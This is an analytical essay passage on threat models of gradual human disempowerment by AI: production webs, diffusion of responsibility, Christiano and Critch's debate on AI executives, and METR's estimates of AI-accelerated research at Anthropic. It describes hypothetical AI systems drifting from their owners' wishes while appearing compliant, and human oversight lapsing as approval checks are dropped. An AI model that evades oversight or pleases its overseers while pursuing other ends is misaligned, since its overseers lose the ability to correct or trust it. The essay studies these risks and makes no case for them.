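Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a similar world five years earlier in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer. Then robots replace the workers, software replaces the chief executive, an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials.

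The simplest closed loop Alexander imagines has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep growing without any human customers.

Alexander doubted that such loops would form except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on. Every chain of orders should therefore end with a human buyer. Every chain of shareholders should likewise end with a human owner. He still worried about drift along very long chains. For instance, if each of 100 layers delivered 99% of what the layer below it wanted, the last would deliver only about 37% of what people wanted (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

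He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive too suddenly for an economy to grow up around it.

### Harm with nobody in charge

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later classified large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, in *TASRA* (2023). Their decision tree first separates harms by whether a single group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If one is, the harm falls into one of five types, depending on what that group expected and intended. These types range from a research prototype with an unexpectedly large impact to a weapon deployed by a state. If no single group is primarily accountable, the harm comes from "diffusion of responsibility", and the production web is one of their examples.

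In a smaller example without robots, employers use a program to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested, and turn those people away. Some of them steal because they cannot find work. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more of these people, and the arrests seem to confirm the predictions.

Critch and Russell also place the 2010 flash crash in this category, and say that people were able to reverse the damage afterwards. The reversal was only partial, because the exchanges let many investors' sales at half price stand. But the example supports their main point, because each trading program in the crash did roughly what its owner wanted. The EU AI Act would have a similar difficulty with a production web, because a thousand systems could each comply with it and still cause harm together.

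### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control well before any loop closed. In their account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. Workers' pay equals about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and broad consent. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

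If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to fund schools or listen to voters. A strike would do little harm to employers. The companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that favored more automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can no longer afford necessities. Relative disempowerment can become absolute. Suppose people's spending makes up 70% of the economy, then grows fivefold while the economy grows a hundredfold. Their share falls to 3.5%, but they can buy five times as much at the old prices. If AI companies then bid up the price of farmland tenfold, people can afford only half as much of it as before.

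This weakens Alexander's point about human buyers, because most people rely on wages to buy things. It does not refute the point, since people could also live on dividends or government payments. Much therefore depends on who owns the automated companies and whether governments share out the gains.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Some governments funded by oil give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people can keep the vote even if their government stops depending on workers' taxes, at least while people still run the government.

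### Would an AI chief executive warn the board?

Paul Christiano works on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their owners want. In a 2021 exchange with Critch, he asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI served the shareholders. Such a company would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but it would use the proceeds for its owners. If food ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure food as it did to secure electricity. It would also tell the board what it expected to happen.

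Critch replied that the board would already have told its AI chief executive to stop checking in, because the meetings slow the company down and its rivals have given theirs up. The AI warns that it will follow the board's wishes less closely without the meetings, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never agree to do so.

Christiano considers an AI misaligned if it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. He seems right about the end of the scenario, where the board members suffocate, since no board wants that. Critch's account of how the board meetings stop is more convincing, because some developers have already turned off their coding agents' approval prompts to save time.

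The two also disagreed about how much a company or investor would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought very little. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, and one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then once the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it is its original share multiplied by

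10,000<sup>(0.95/0.99 − 1)</sup> ≈ 0.69

The group would still have more than two thirds of its original share. Christiano's rough estimate was about half. Critch thought that ignoring human values might bring larger advantages early on, each too small to alarm a regulator but decisive in total. Neither had measurements, and the result depends heavily on how much looking after people slows the group's growth. If it slowed growth by 40% instead of 4%, the group's share would fall to 2.5% of what it had been.

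### Governments and popular resistance

In the same discussion, Carl Shulman thought governments would step in. He argued that the major powers regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers gave them honest forecasts, a few governments could force everyone else to slow down. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their AI this century until humanity died out.

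The EU's treatment of machinery gives some support to both of them. Lawmakers gave in to industry by moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach, but they gave up little control because they also required comparable rules in machinery law.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds to gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding toward disaster "without meaningful opposition". In practice, people form movements, fight over new technology and sometimes reverse its course. They may also react to what they expect AI to do before it happens, like depositors in a bank run. Jedlička thinks these early reactions could cause the greatest disruption.

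This is a good reason to doubt that the transition would be smooth, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push aside those who resist. Their argument also implies that resistance works best early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

### How much of the story exists today

The first two steps have some support. DoorDash, for example, has handed most of the purchasing for its convenience stores to software. Purchasing is a narrow part of management, and the example does not show that firms will fail if they keep people in charge.

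There is much less evidence for automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Most known business agents still deal with a person. Nobody runs a whole industry without human labor, and even the A-Lab, which made only small batches of powder, needed staff when its robots had problems. The final steps, in which such companies escape control and exhaust essential resources, have no present-day example.

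### AI that helps to build the next AI

In one existing pipeline, an AI model can write software that helps train and test its successor, which may then write better software. Critch's story has a similar loop, in which one company's engineering assistant upgrades the management assistant.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

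Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If coding took up 60% of her time and became eight times as fast, while the rest of her work took as long as before, she would get through her work only about 2.1 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used several economic models to estimate that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

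METR measured progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main finding is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

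That figure is uncertain. Scores on an index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

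*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This makes the feedback loop in Critch's story more plausible. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could run a company, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and few management tasks have clear answers.

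Anthropic's pipeline is also far from a production web. It runs inside one company, needs chips and electricity from others, and has to earn money from outside customers. Anthropic's employees can still decide what to build and when to stop.

The assessment offers a small example of competition limiting what outsiders can see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Auditors in Critch's story fail because the companies leave no records they can understand. METR's staff did see the evidence, but they could not publish it, so other experts cannot check their interpretation.

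Rapid progress also makes oversight harder. If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic's models advanced as much during METR's eleven weeks at the company as they would have in about 22 weeks at the old rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's August risk report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.
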